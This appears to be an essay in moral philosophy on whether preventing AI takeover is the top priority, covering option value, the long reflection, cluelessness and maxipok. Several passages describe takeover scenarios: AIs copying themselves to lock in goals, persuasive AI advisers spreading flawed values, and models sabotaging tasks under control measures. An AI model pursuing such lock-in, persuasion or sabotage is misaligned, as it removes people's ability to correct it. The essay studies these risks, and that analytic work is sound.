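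An AI takeover could be a catastrophe even if our species survived. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an AI that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as we conserve giant pandas. They count this as an existential catastrophe.

They reject Max-PS because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but an AI could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare its current goals with the originals. The AIs' goals at the time of takeover could then shape the world for as long as their civilisation lasted. Someone who counted only survival would not care whether that world contained happy minds, miserable ones or none.

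## Does survival let later generations correct our moral mistakes?

People who stay in control can change their minds, while AIs that took permanent control might never change their goals. Slavery, for example, was once legal in much of the world, and later generations abolished it. So even someone who doesn't know whether the future will be good may have a reason to prevent catastrophe. If humanity survives and the future turns out badly, later generations might still change it or end it, but nobody can undo extinction or a loss of control to AI. We should therefore leave the choice to later people who know more.

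Option value is the value of being able to choose later, with better knowledge. A city that is unsure whether to demolish an old theatre can wait a year and still demolish it, but it can't undo a demolition. In a passage that Rozendal quotes, MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity continues to exist, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future". He thought it more realistic that we would greatly reduce the population than choose extinction.

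### Bostrom's four conditions

Bostrom starts from the possibility that we are deeply confused about what is valuable. Suppose a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, and everyone agreed on one. We could still choose a future that looked wonderful and was badly flawed. Instead of choosing now, he thinks, we should try to reach a state that meets four conditions:

- We have far more intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgment.
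- We are far better at solving problems that require global coordination.
- We have far more technology and physical resources.
- Our values have not become corrupted on the way, and have improved if possible.

More knowledge would help us see what each option involves, and coordination and technology would give us more options. The fourth condition makes it more likely that we would still want to choose well.

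The order in which we meet these conditions matters, because a civilisation that gets dangerous technology before it has enough insight and coordination might destroy itself. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or drift through space for a long time, but one that hovers will crash when its fuel runs out. He wants humanity to find a safe path to a stable state rather than stay where it is. Ideally, we would also be able to end our own existence in the unlikely case that long deliberation showed this to be best, though he adds that this ability might help only if we were already wise enough not to use it by mistake.

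### A long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed setting aside a period, which they call the long reflection, for this deliberation. As *What is existential security?* explains, Ord thinks humanity should first reach a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, then reflect on what it wants, and only then try to achieve its potential. He suggests the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned a million years. Even a million years would be short compared with the billions that might follow.

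The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) that humanity could not put off major changes for so long. He argues that many small local changes add up within decades to changes that are too difficult to reverse, and that preventing them would take a world government much more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. The reflection could also cause the lock-in it was meant to avoid, because people might come to see a static world as ideal, and a small group could prolong the reflection forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

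Ord's proposal is less rigid than this. He would require confidence about our broad aims only before bold actions that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, and he prefers the bare minimum of binding international rules. But if Hanson is right about how small changes accumulate, controlling only bold actions would not keep every option open. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also warns that limits on material progress might make people worse at reflecting. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* notes that humanity might have to make some irreversible choices to become safe, so security and reflection may not be separate stages.

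MacAskill now uses the broader term "viatopia" for any state from which humanity could find its way to an excellent future. In an article for Forethought, he compares us to lost travellers who don't know where to go but know they should climb to higher ground. The long reflection is only one proposal for what viatopia might be.

### Would later generations find the truth?

MacAskill and colleagues give a strong reason to think our moral views need correction. Every past generation committed great wrongs because of false moral views, so it would be very surprising if ours were the first to get morality even broadly right.

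But they also show that the value of moral inquiry depends heavily on how reliable it is. In their example, the leader of a foundation can fund malaria nets or better conditions for hens. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions don't matter, but if they do, helping the hens would do 38 times as much good as the nets. She should be willing to spend 27% of her budget to learn the answer for certain, 18.5% for an answer that is 90% reliable, and 2.9% for one that is 75% reliable. If the answer is only 70% reliable, she should spend nothing, because it couldn't change her decision. An answer in favour of the hens would raise her credence that their conditions matter from 1% to 2.3%, and she would need about 2.6% to fund them instead.

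Humanity faces the same problem if long reflection would not reliably lead to better views. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask whether future decision-makers will avoid major moral mistakes, want to do good and be able to do it. Their Forethought essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, argues that we should not expect this to happen widely, even under reasonably good conditions. If there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes, people who reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best.

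Because people disagree about morality, it also matters whose options survival keeps open. A reader of *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* points out that humanity might reflect carefully and still accept enormous suffering for the sake of other goods, or endorse harsh retribution. Similarly, we would not be reassured if machines that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips first spent a long time considering whether to make them green or blue.

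### The futures that most need correction

To correct our moral mistakes, later generations must find the truth, care about it enough to act against their own interests, and be able to act together. A little progress in wisdom or cooperation would not be enough. For example, Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that if later generations decided that settling space would be wrong, they might have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every group from going ahead.

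This leads to Rozendal's main objection, which he also published separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. Survival gives us option value only if later generations are willing and able to change a bad future. But people who are wise, altruistic and well coordinated probably won't have created a bad future. The worst futures are likely to come from powerful people or AIs that are careless, cruel or unable to cooperate, and those people or AIs are the least likely to change them.

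Gloor makes the same objection on behalf of people with suffering-focused views, who expect much of the future's suffering to come from events that nobody with compassion controls. If we prevent extinction and leave moral philosophy to our descendants, they will act on a suffering-focused view "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

The objection leaves some option value, because wise people could still discover a fact about the universe that changed their view of whether to settle it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also distinguish between two reasons for doubting that the future will be good. Leaving the decision to future people gains a lot for someone who trusts them but can't decide how much weight suffering should have, and nothing for someone who doubts that they will be altruistic.

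### An example

Suppose survival has a 50% chance of a good future worth 100, a 40% chance of a mildly bad one worth −20, and a 10% chance of a terrible one worth −520. Extinction is worth 0 because it leaves nobody. If nobody ever corrects a bad future, survival has an expected value of 50 − 8 − 52 = −10, slightly worse than extinction.

Now suppose that later generations can end some of the bad futures, early enough to bring their value up to 0.

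| Bad futures that later generations end | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| None | −10 |
| Half of each kind | +20 |
| All the mildly bad ones, none of the terrible ones | −2 |
| All the terrible ones, none of the mildly bad ones | +42 |

*Value of survival in an illustrative case, compared with 0 for extinction.*

If people end half of all bad futures, and the terrible ones are as likely to end as the others, survival is clearly better than extinction. But if they end four out of five bad futures, and those are only the mildly bad ones, survival is still worse than extinction. A single overall probability of correction can therefore be very misleading.

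People who can end a mildly bad future can often improve it instead. If they turned all the mildly bad futures into good ones, survival would be worth 90 − 52 = 38. This seems a much better reason for hope than the possibility of collective extinction. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that a good estimate of the future's value already includes people's ability to learn and adapt. Someone who chose 50% because she expects people to fix their mistakes can't count that benefit again. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore count only the option of not settling space, and find that it has a small value of 0.07 in a model that gives a 90% chance that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

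The example also assumes that correction comes early. Ending a terrible future after a million years does nothing for those who have already suffered.

### How AI changes the balance

The example values extinction at 0. Mogensen notes that this may be wrong if a misaligned AI remains. If the AI's civilisation would be worth −20 on average and nobody could correct it, human survival would be better than the takeover in every row of the table. We could then prefer survival without being optimistic about later generations, as long as we expected them to do better than the AI.

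Aligned AI could help with Bostrom's first two conditions. It might find errors in moral arguments, predict the effects of a policy or help rival countries reach an agreement. It could also reduce other extinction risks, which would give people more time to think. AIs could supply arguments and evidence while people made the final decisions, at least until people had good reason to trust the AIs' judgment.

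But an AI that is good at helping people reason might also be good at persuading them. According to Forethought's summary of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, false ideas that spread easily are one thing that could prevent moral convergence. If most people relied on a few AI advisers, a mistake in those advisers' values could spread to everyone, and Bostrom's fourth condition would fail without anyone noticing.

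People might also use aligned AI to stop moral inquiry too soon. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill warns that if we lock in today's best guesses, we risk making errors permanent before we can see them. An AI that perfectly carried out its makers' values would make their moral errors permanent if they told it never to accept changes. An AI told to work out what is right and impose the answer at once would do the same with its own errors.

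AI-enforced institutions could remove both people's ability to correct moral mistakes and their will to do so. Bostrom suggests that a regime might watch everyone and also use drugs or other brain-altering treatments to make its own overthrow impossible. Rozendal adds that rulers who could design new minds might never create rebellious ones. A population designed to approve of its government could debate freely for a million years and never object to it.

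Distance could have a similar effect even without a dictator. DiGiovanni warns that if people or AIs settle space before they have reflected enough, their civilisations may be too far apart to coordinate. If people on Earth then discovered a terrible mistake, they might have no way to stop it elsewhere. In that case, humanity would have survived but lost the ability to correct its mistakes, which is what made survival seem safe.

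### Survival or the ability to revise?

If we want to survive so that we can correct our moral mistakes, we have the same reason to avoid anything else that would stop us from correcting them. A permanent dictatorship would stop us as surely as extinction would. The option-value argument therefore gives us no reason to accept such a dictatorship in order to survive, although the people whose lives it saved would have other reasons to accept it.

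Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction. One project would raise this to 95%, and another would let later generations end a tenth of the terrible futures. A pessimist who accepts the probabilities in the example, and expects people to end all the mildly bad futures, values survival at −2. For her, the first project is worth −0.1 and the second about 4.7. An optimist who gives a terrible future only a 1% chance, and a good one 59%, values survival at 53.8. For him, the first project is worth about 2.7 and the second about 0.5. Both think the second project makes things better, but the optimist would still rank the first higher.

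Avoiding lock-in is not always good either, because it leaves open the option of creating a hell. A bad lock-in, like any other existential catastrophe, might prevent a worse one.

Whether to leave a question open depends on whether we expect later generations to answer it better than we would. We would lose little by permanently banning the torture of digital minds, because we are unlikely to discover a good reason for it, and the ban could protect those minds from crueller generations. We would lose much more by permanently deciding who may settle the galaxy, and with what kinds of minds, because we know little about what would make such a civilisation good.

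## Can we know whether work against AI catastrophe does more good than harm?

A donor who is certain that an AI takeover would be terrible still has to find a way to make one less likely without causing something worse. Research on controlling AI systems might prevent a disaster, but it might also help companies build more powerful systems sooner or make them complacent about the systems they already have. If the donor can't tell whether the good effects outweigh the bad ones, everyone's agreement that a takeover would be terrible isn't enough for her to decide whether to fund the research. Philosophers call her clueless if she has no justified view on whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of an alternative.

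### When unforeseeable effects cancel out

James Lenman described the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, without knowing that Adolf Hitler will be one of her descendants. Almost any action can affect who is born later, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman took this as an objection to consequentialism because, if the theory were true, we would hardly ever know which of our actions are right.

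Consequentialists can reply that the bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than to expect someone who would prevent a tyranny. If the good and bad possibilities are evenly matched, they cancel out in expectation, and he can decide based on what he can foresee. Greaves accepts this reply in *Cluelessness* (2016), but only for what she calls simple cluelessness. In cases of complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect an action's long-term effects to be good, specific reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Malaria nets, for example, save children's lives and may also change the size of later populations. A larger population might produce more inventions but might also do more damage to the environment.

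AI safety research raises the complex problem. The objection to it is that it might speed up AI development or make companies complacent, and we have some reason to expect both. Nobody objects to it because a researcher on the way to work might delay a stranger and so change who is born.

### Why a range of probabilities matters

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Its expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the evidence showed that p was 0.6, its expected value would be +2, which is better than doing nothing. But the evidence may be too weak to support a single value of p. If p could reasonably be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected value could be anywhere from −2 to +4.

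Someone in this position has imprecise credences, meaning that she has a set of probabilities rather than a single one, and no good reason to pick one over the others. According to the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. On this rule, the action is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

It isn't equally good either. If two options are equal, adding a small bonus to one makes it the better option. But in this example, a bonus of 1 moves the range to between −1 and +5, which still includes negative values. One more weak argument for a charity may therefore leave a clueless donor as clueless as before.

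A measure that certainly does some good is not always the better choice. A safe action worth exactly 1 is better than doing nothing, but it can't be compared with an action that might be worth −2 or +4. This weakens the idea that preventing catastrophe is a safe choice. Even if a safety measure was beneficial on every reasonable estimate, it might not be better than another project whose effects were unclear.

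Mogensen applies the maximality rule to charity in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He compares a charity that distributes malaria nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. The nets look far better if we count only lives saved soon. But the long-term effects are probably much larger, and reasonable people can disagree widely about them, so Mogensen doubts that the rule requires us to prefer the nets. He concludes that no compelling decision theory supports the usual priorities of effective altruists while also taking the long-term future seriously and accounting for how uncertain we are.

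Mogensen's uncertainty may not go far enough. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness* points out that he leaves out aliens who might settle space if we don't, and important considerations that nobody has thought of yet. It also criticizes him for never directly arguing that the maximality rule is better than trusting our intuition.

### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni bases his own argument on considerations nobody has thought of. He says we are unaware of a possible outcome if it has never occurred to us, or if we can picture it only in outline. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" could mean that the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, or that it leaves 1% of the reachable universe to humans. To evaluate a takeover, we would have to weigh countless such versions, most of which we have never imagined.

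DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument with three premises:

- **Normative.** We are justified in preferring one action to another for its impartial consequences only if we in some sense expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action seems good as a rule of thumb.
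- **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no basis for expecting that the ideal version of ourselves would rank either action higher, or would rank them equally.
- **Empirical.** Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that impartial concern for everyone, now and in the future, never justifies preferring one action to another. This applies as much to the choice between spending money to save a life and wasting that money as it does to AI safety.

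The empirical premise depends partly on how we come to think of new considerations. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds, and then learn that public sympathy for AIs could help misaligned ones take over. You could conclude that the campaign probably has other hidden dangers, or that you have now found the main one. To decide, you would need to know how likely you were to notice different kinds of danger, which depends on what you find interesting, what you happen to read and whom you talk to. DiGiovanni compares this to searching under a streetlight, with no reason to think the lit part of the street is typical.

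### A model of AI control

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the argument to AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. He assumes this work matters mostly because it changes who settles space and locks in their values. He then gives ranges for the work's effect on the probability of each outcome and for the value of that outcome.

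| Outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AIs settle space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fairly benevolent humans settle space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Fairly malevolent humans settle space | Whatever balances the other changes | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

*DiGiovanni's ranges for the effects of work on AI control.*

To find the net effect, we multiply each change in probability by the value of the outcome and add up the results. In one case, control work lowers the chance of rogue AIs by 2 points. It raises the chance of benevolent humans by 1 point, of malevolent humans by 0.1 and of anything else by 0.9. If the outcomes are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the net effect is

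−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the net effect is −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives two more pairs of cases in which a change within the ranges reverses the result.

| What changes | Net effect before | Net effect after |
|---|---|---|
| The future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2, not 2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
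| The work raises the chance of rogue AIs by half a point instead of lowering it by half a point | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Most of the probability taken from rogue AIs goes to "anything else" instead of benevolent humans | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

*How the sign of the net effect changes in DiGiovanni's model.*

A good intervention therefore has to aim at a better outcome than the one it prevents, and make that outcome more likely without side effects that outweigh the benefit. DiGiovanni thinks AI control might fail either condition. Humans might reflect less than AIs before locking in their values. Even if control work prevents a takeover, it might worsen a race between countries that ends in a war with new weapons.

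He says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and that this is the point, because we have no grounds for narrower ranges. But some of the cases depend on combinations that many people would reject. In the original case in the first row, control work does good only if the future under benevolent humans is worth more than about 1.4, twice as much as the future under rogue AIs, because half the probability taken from the AIs goes to outcomes worth nothing or less. Someone who thinks rogue AIs would create nothing of value can set the value of their future at 0, and control work then does good in both cases in that row. She would still need to show that it lowers the risk of a takeover and that its side effects don't outweigh that benefit.

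DiGiovanni evaluates all the outcomes by a single impartial standard, and the net effect still switches between positive and negative, so the disagreement here isn't between moral theories. If he is right, even someone who is certain of the total view can't know whether control work makes the future better.

### Are such wide ranges reasonable?

In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Greaves and MacAskill deny that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100, a hundred-thousandth of their own lowest estimate. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how badly such efforts could backfire. He is concerned that the efforts might do more harm than good, rather than that their benefit might be tiny.

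Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety funding is as likely to backfire as to succeed. DiGiovanni's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a person can be clueless about whether the funding does more good than harm as long as some reasonable probabilities favour each answer. To refute him, Greaves and MacAskill would have to show that all probabilities that favour "more harm" are unreasonable.

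They argue that unawareness is no more of a problem for expected value than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases we lack information and can still make trade-offs. We could treat everything we haven't imagined as one extra possibility, a "catch-all", and give it a probability and a value. DiGiovanni replies that any value we give the catch-all is arbitrary because we can't describe what is in it, whereas under ordinary uncertainty we can at least describe the outcomes we are trading off.

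Perhaps the value of the unknown effects is the same whatever we do. MacAskill takes this view of the chain of accidents that changes who is born. Nate Soares similarly thinks we should ignore surprises in general if we have no idea whether they count for or against an action. DiGiovanni objects that we do have some information about them, because each new consideration should change our view of what else we might be missing. Even if the unknown effects were perfectly balanced before the discovery about digital minds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were still balanced afterwards.

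Robi Rahman, a reader, saw this as good news, because if we have information about which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions at once, and we don't know what the overall correction should be, which is different from having a reason to make no correction.

Richard Ngo raises a harder problem for the argument. We are also unaware of many possible results of everyday decisions and can't model those decisions precisely, but nobody thinks we are clueless about whether to look before crossing a road. DiGiovanni replies that the amount of ignorance matters. We are clueless when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. We understand roads well enough that every reasonable way of filling in the details gives the same answer, at least about our own safety. We understand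 very little about superintelligence or about civilisations spread through space, and people trying to do the most good have repeatedly made discoveries that reversed their earlier conclusions.

This reply seems right about extreme cases, but it makes the argument a matter of degree. Researchers can observe some effects of AI safety research within months, such as whether a method detects a deceptive model, but nobody will observe others for thousands of years. Someone could agree with DiGiovanni that we are ignorant of the distant effects but disagree about how far that ignorance extends.

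### Is a best guess good enough?

Many people respond that we should make our best guess and act on it. Soares imagines someone forcing you at gunpoint to name the exact minute of an event. You would feel silly giving such a precise answer, but you would give your best guess. DiGiovanni agrees that we always have to choose something, but denies that this gives us an impartial reason to choose one thing over another.

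Gregory Lewis argues that our guesses about which actions do more good only need to be slightly better than chance. He thinks making them is similar to forecasting world politics, where forecasters have done better than chance on difficult questions. But forecasters can check their answers, while nobody has ever been able to check a judgment about an action's total consequences. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that even forecasters' success in politics doesn't settle how precise our probabilities should be, especially in unfamiliar fields.

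DiGiovanni accepts that the record is some evidence that our guesses are better than chance. But he thinks we also have evidence that they are biased, and no clear way to weigh the two. Adding weak evidence to this is like adding the bonus of 1 to an action worth between −2 and +4, since the total could still be negative.

Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, instead treats an estimate as the current output of an unfinished calculation. This is because when a new argument changes our mind, we often knew all the relevant facts already and just hadn't put them together. West's view makes it less surprising that our estimates keep changing, but it doesn't show whether an estimate is accurate enough to act on when most of the calculation remains.

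Another argument for making precise comparisons is that people who don't make them can lose money for nothing. Suppose Ann can't compare two charities, A and B, and a $10 difference wouldn't change that. She has a voucher for a donation to A. She may exchange it for a voucher for B, since neither is better. She may then pay $10 to exchange that voucher for one for A, which leaves her with what she started with, minus $10.

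Johan Gustafsson uses this kind of case, called a money pump, to argue against the idea that options can be incomparable. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes Ann must ignore her past choices when deciding what to do next. If she may consider them, she can remember that she once had the voucher for A and refuse to pay to get it back. He also thinks that even if the money pump shows Ann would be better off if she could compare the charities, it doesn't show which one does more good.

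### Options that are never best

In June 2026 the EA Forum invited readers to refute the unawareness argument and received 76 essays. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, the judges awarded three prizes but withheld another of up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, so the result mainly shows that the essays did not persuade people who already took the argument seriously.

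Elliott Thornley (2026) won with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He imagines that you know so little about whether some claim is true that its probability could reasonably be anything from below 1% to above 99%. You can choose an action that saves 100 people if the claim is true, one that saves 100 people if it is false, or a third that saves one person for certain.

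On the normative premise, you have no reason to prefer either gamble to saving one person. Betting that the claim is true saves less than one life in expectation if the claim's probability is below 1%, and so does betting that it is false if its probability is above 99%. But saving one person is never the best of the three options, and Thornley thinks it would plainly be wrong to choose it.

You could also toss a fair coin to decide which way to bet. This gives a 50% chance of saving 100 people whether or not the claim is true, so it saves 50 lives in expectation on every probability in your set. So it is better than saving one person, even by the maximality rule. Thornley shows that, under fairly general conditions, for any option that is never best, some random mixture of options is better. DiGiovanni's conclusion that we can never justify a preference would then be false even if all his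 premises were true.

Real options that are never best are harder to find. Thornley suggested a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish, because we could hardly have a reason to think $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that $5 might still be exactly as good as the other amounts, in which case it could be one of the best options. Thornley conceded that his test doesn't work. We would instead have to ask whether careful reflection could lead us to rank the donation at least equal to everything else we could do, which is much harder to answer.

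His argument also has an odd consequence, which Clifton pointed out. It implies that you should prefer tossing the coin to saving one person. But once the coin has landed, you will have to bet one way, and you won't think that bet is better than saving one person. So you prefer a plan that you know you will stop preferring when you learn more. Caspar Hare and others have used conflicts like this to argue that options can't be incomparable, since it seems we should defer to what we will think when we know more. DiGiovanni answers, as he does about money pumps, that we can't tell from such principles which option has better consequences.

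Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities, such as your best guess. This would allow someone who expects AI safety research to do the most good to fund it, but it would also allow someone with different reasonable probabilities to do the opposite. Clifton gives the example of working for a relatively responsible AI company, which might be best on one estimate and terrible on another, where campaigning for a pause is best. The rule permits both choices, but it gives neither person a reason that should persuade the other.

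### Better to some degree

Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, blames cluelessness on the maximality rule. Suppose an action will have an effect between adding a billionth of a second of torture and preventing an enormous amount of it. Under the rule, we can't say whether the action is better than doing nothing, because one estimate is slightly negative. If a tiny piece of evidence then makes that estimate slightly positive, the action becomes better than doing nothing. Vinding finds it implausible that so little evidence could decide the matter when everything else we knew counted for nothing.

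He thinks one action can be better than another to some degree. As a simple measure, he divides the midpoint of the range of expected values by half the range's width. An action worth between −2 and +4 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 3, so it is better than doing nothing to degree 1/3. An action that is better on every estimate scores 1.

How much this helps the case for AI safety depends on the ranges. If we allow every combination of the numbers in DiGiovanni's model, the net effect of control work runs from about −0.085 to +0.092. On Vinding's measure, control work is then better than doing nothing to degree 0.04, and he accepts that scores close to zero may be too vague to guide anyone. Someone with narrower ranges could get a much higher score, but she would have to justify those ranges.

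Another objection, from Clifton, is that adding the same background consequences to two options can reverse their order under Vinding's method, which compares the midpoints of their ranges. Clifton also doubts that we know the ends of the ranges well enough to calculate a midpoint. Vinding offers the formula only as an example, and thinks that some rule with degrees must be better than one without them. He recommends research and saving flexible resources, which would let people act on considerations they discover later. DiGiovanni thinks these strategies could also have large unintended effects.

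Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) tests the argument with a button that is certain to make humanity vanish at once. If we are clueless about every action's total consequences, we have no impartial reason not to press it. A character in the paper takes this to show that the most radical versions of the argument are implausible. DiGiovanni generally distrusts such intuitions, because we can't perceive an action's total consequences and have to work them out. Nobody in AI safety has a tool as reliable as the button, so Buhler's case does less to answer the worry that real safety work might backfire.

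### Setting aside what we can't weigh

Perhaps we should base our decisions only on the consequences we aren't clueless about. Philosophers call this bracketing. A donor who knows that malaria nets will save children, but has no idea whether their long-term effects are good or bad, can set those effects aside and buy the nets. She only has to think that the long-term effects give her no usable reason either way, not that they cancel out.

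Bracketing tends to favour aims we can achieve soon, because we usually understand an action's early effects better than its late ones. DiGiovanni thinks that someone who accepts bracketing should arguably prioritise such aims. These could still include AI safety, since an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive today. But if we were clueless about how our work affects later generations, we would no longer count their value, which made the case for prevention so strong on the total view.

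It is less clear what we should set aside. Suppose a policy would take one unit of wellbeing from Amy, give ten units to either Ben or Cal, and take one from the other. The chance that Ben gains could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

For Ben, the expected effect runs from −0.45 to +9.45, so we can't say whether the policy is good for him, and the same is true of Cal. Bottom-up bracketing goes person by person and sets aside everyone for whom the effect is unclear. That leaves only Amy, who loses one unit, so on this approach we should reject the policy. But Ben and Cal together certainly gain nine units, so all three people together gain eight. Top-down bracketing favours the policy because it goes by the largest group for which the effect is clear, which here is all three people.

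An essay by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, which tied with Vinding's for second place, defends the bottom-up version. According to Aldred and Tremlett, it mainly argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so we shouldn't override Amy's complaint for the sake of a group if none of its members has a clear complaint of their own. Mogensen replied that this depends on how we identify people. If we call whoever turns out to lose "Twiggy", we can be certain that the policy is bad for Twiggy.

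DiGiovanni found the essay's approach promising but doubts that bracketing will tell us what to do. Malaria nets are probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so we can't set aside the future and count only the present. He also objects that we can divide up an action's effects in many ways, and different divisions support different actions. For example, a donor might separate the children saved now from everything else, or she might separate the effect of one possible risk to future generations and reach the opposite conclusion.

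### What is left if we are clueless

If the unawareness argument succeeds, it removes the impartial consequentialist case for preventing an AI catastrophe, but it does not show that prevention is bad or pointless. It also removes the case for leaving AI companies alone, if that case depends on what would be best for everyone in the long run. DiGiovanni applies the argument to any value system that covers very distant effects, so it also threatens suffering-focused recommendations about the far future.

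*A case for ignoring unawareness* (Toby Crisford, 2026) discusses the response that we lose nothing by assuming the argument is wrong, because if it is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another. This is true only for someone who cares about nothing except total consequences. As Crisford acknowledges, DiGiovanni answers that other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, would still count. If impartial consequences give us no guidance, we may have to rely on those reasons alone.

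How this cluelessness affects someone unsure which moral theory is true depends on how she combines the theories. Suppose she uses expected choiceworthiness and has a credence of 40% in the total view, on which a safety project could be worth anything from −100 to +100. If her other theories together add 5, the project's overall score runs from −35 to +45, so her cluelessness about its value on the total view leaves her clueless about the whole decision. In a moral parliament, the total view's delegates could instead abstain and let the others decide, in which case the theory that dominated the decision when its stakes seemed enormous would have no influence on it.

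Duties that don't depend on total consequences still apply when we can't predict those consequences. An AI company that gambles with people's lives can't excuse itself by pointing out that nobody knows how the next million years will go. Drunk drivers can't use that excuse either, although their accidents also change who is born.

Concern for people alive today also remains, but it can justify a particular safety measure only if there is evidence that the measure will protect them. DiGiovanni thinks we can trust our judgment about an action on a given scale if we understand in depth how it works and have a record of success in similar situations. AI developers can test whether a control method catches a model that is sabotaging its task, and learn from the method's failures. But they have no record of preventing takeovers by systems more capable than humans. Someone who cares only about the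 next few decades can avoid most of the cluelessness about the distant future, but she still has to find out whether the work she funds makes a takeover less likely.

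## Does agreement that catastrophe is bad make preventing it the first priority?

Suppose the donor finds research that makes an AI takeover less likely. Before she makes it her first priority, she has to compare it with the other things her money could do. That comparison depends on how much the research lowers the risk, how much the future is worth, and whether she could improve that future in some other way.

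### What a billion dollars might buy

Take the 2021 assumption by Greaves and MacAskill that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. If the future would otherwise contain N lives, each $100 is then as valuable as saving

N × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁷ = N × 10⁻¹² lives

The result is proportional to N, and they use three values for N. The smallest is based on humanity staying on Earth for another million years. The middle one is equivalent to a one in a billion chance that biological humans settle the solar system. They think any reasonable estimate would be at least as high as the largest. They make similar calculations for strengthening health systems against pandemics and for finding the remaining large asteroids.

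| Expected future lives | AI safety | Pandemics | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |

*Lives saved in expectation per $100, according to Greaves and MacAskill. Malaria nets save 0.025.*

Only AI safety beats the nets on all three figures. By the formula, it beats them whenever the future would contain more than 25 billion lives, about three times the number of people alive today. But the AI estimate has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety. They chose numbers they thought were very cautious, given that experts tended to put the risk at 1% to 10%.

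The estimate also applies to a world where only one major foundation made AI risk a key focus, and that foundation spent less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument, and are unsure the argument would still work if the world already spent 10% of its income on the long-term future. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, MacAskill pointed to dozens of organisations working on AI takeover and engineered diseases, so a donor today can't assume that the 2021 estimate still holds.

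These numbers also don't measure how preventing catastrophe compares with other ways of improving the distant future. If 10²⁴ people will live, making all their lives slightly better would be enormously valuable too.

### A safer future that is worse

This is the basis of the case against maxipok in the Forethought paper by MacAskill and Assadi. They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with 0 for the value after a catastrophe. If P₀ and K₀ describe what happens when we waste our resources, and P₁ and K₁ what happens when we act, the gain is

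(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

They call the first part existential impact and the second part trajectory impact. Maxipok tells us to look only at the first.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government is worth 1, the gain from creating it is

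(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Maxipok recommends the government anyway, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

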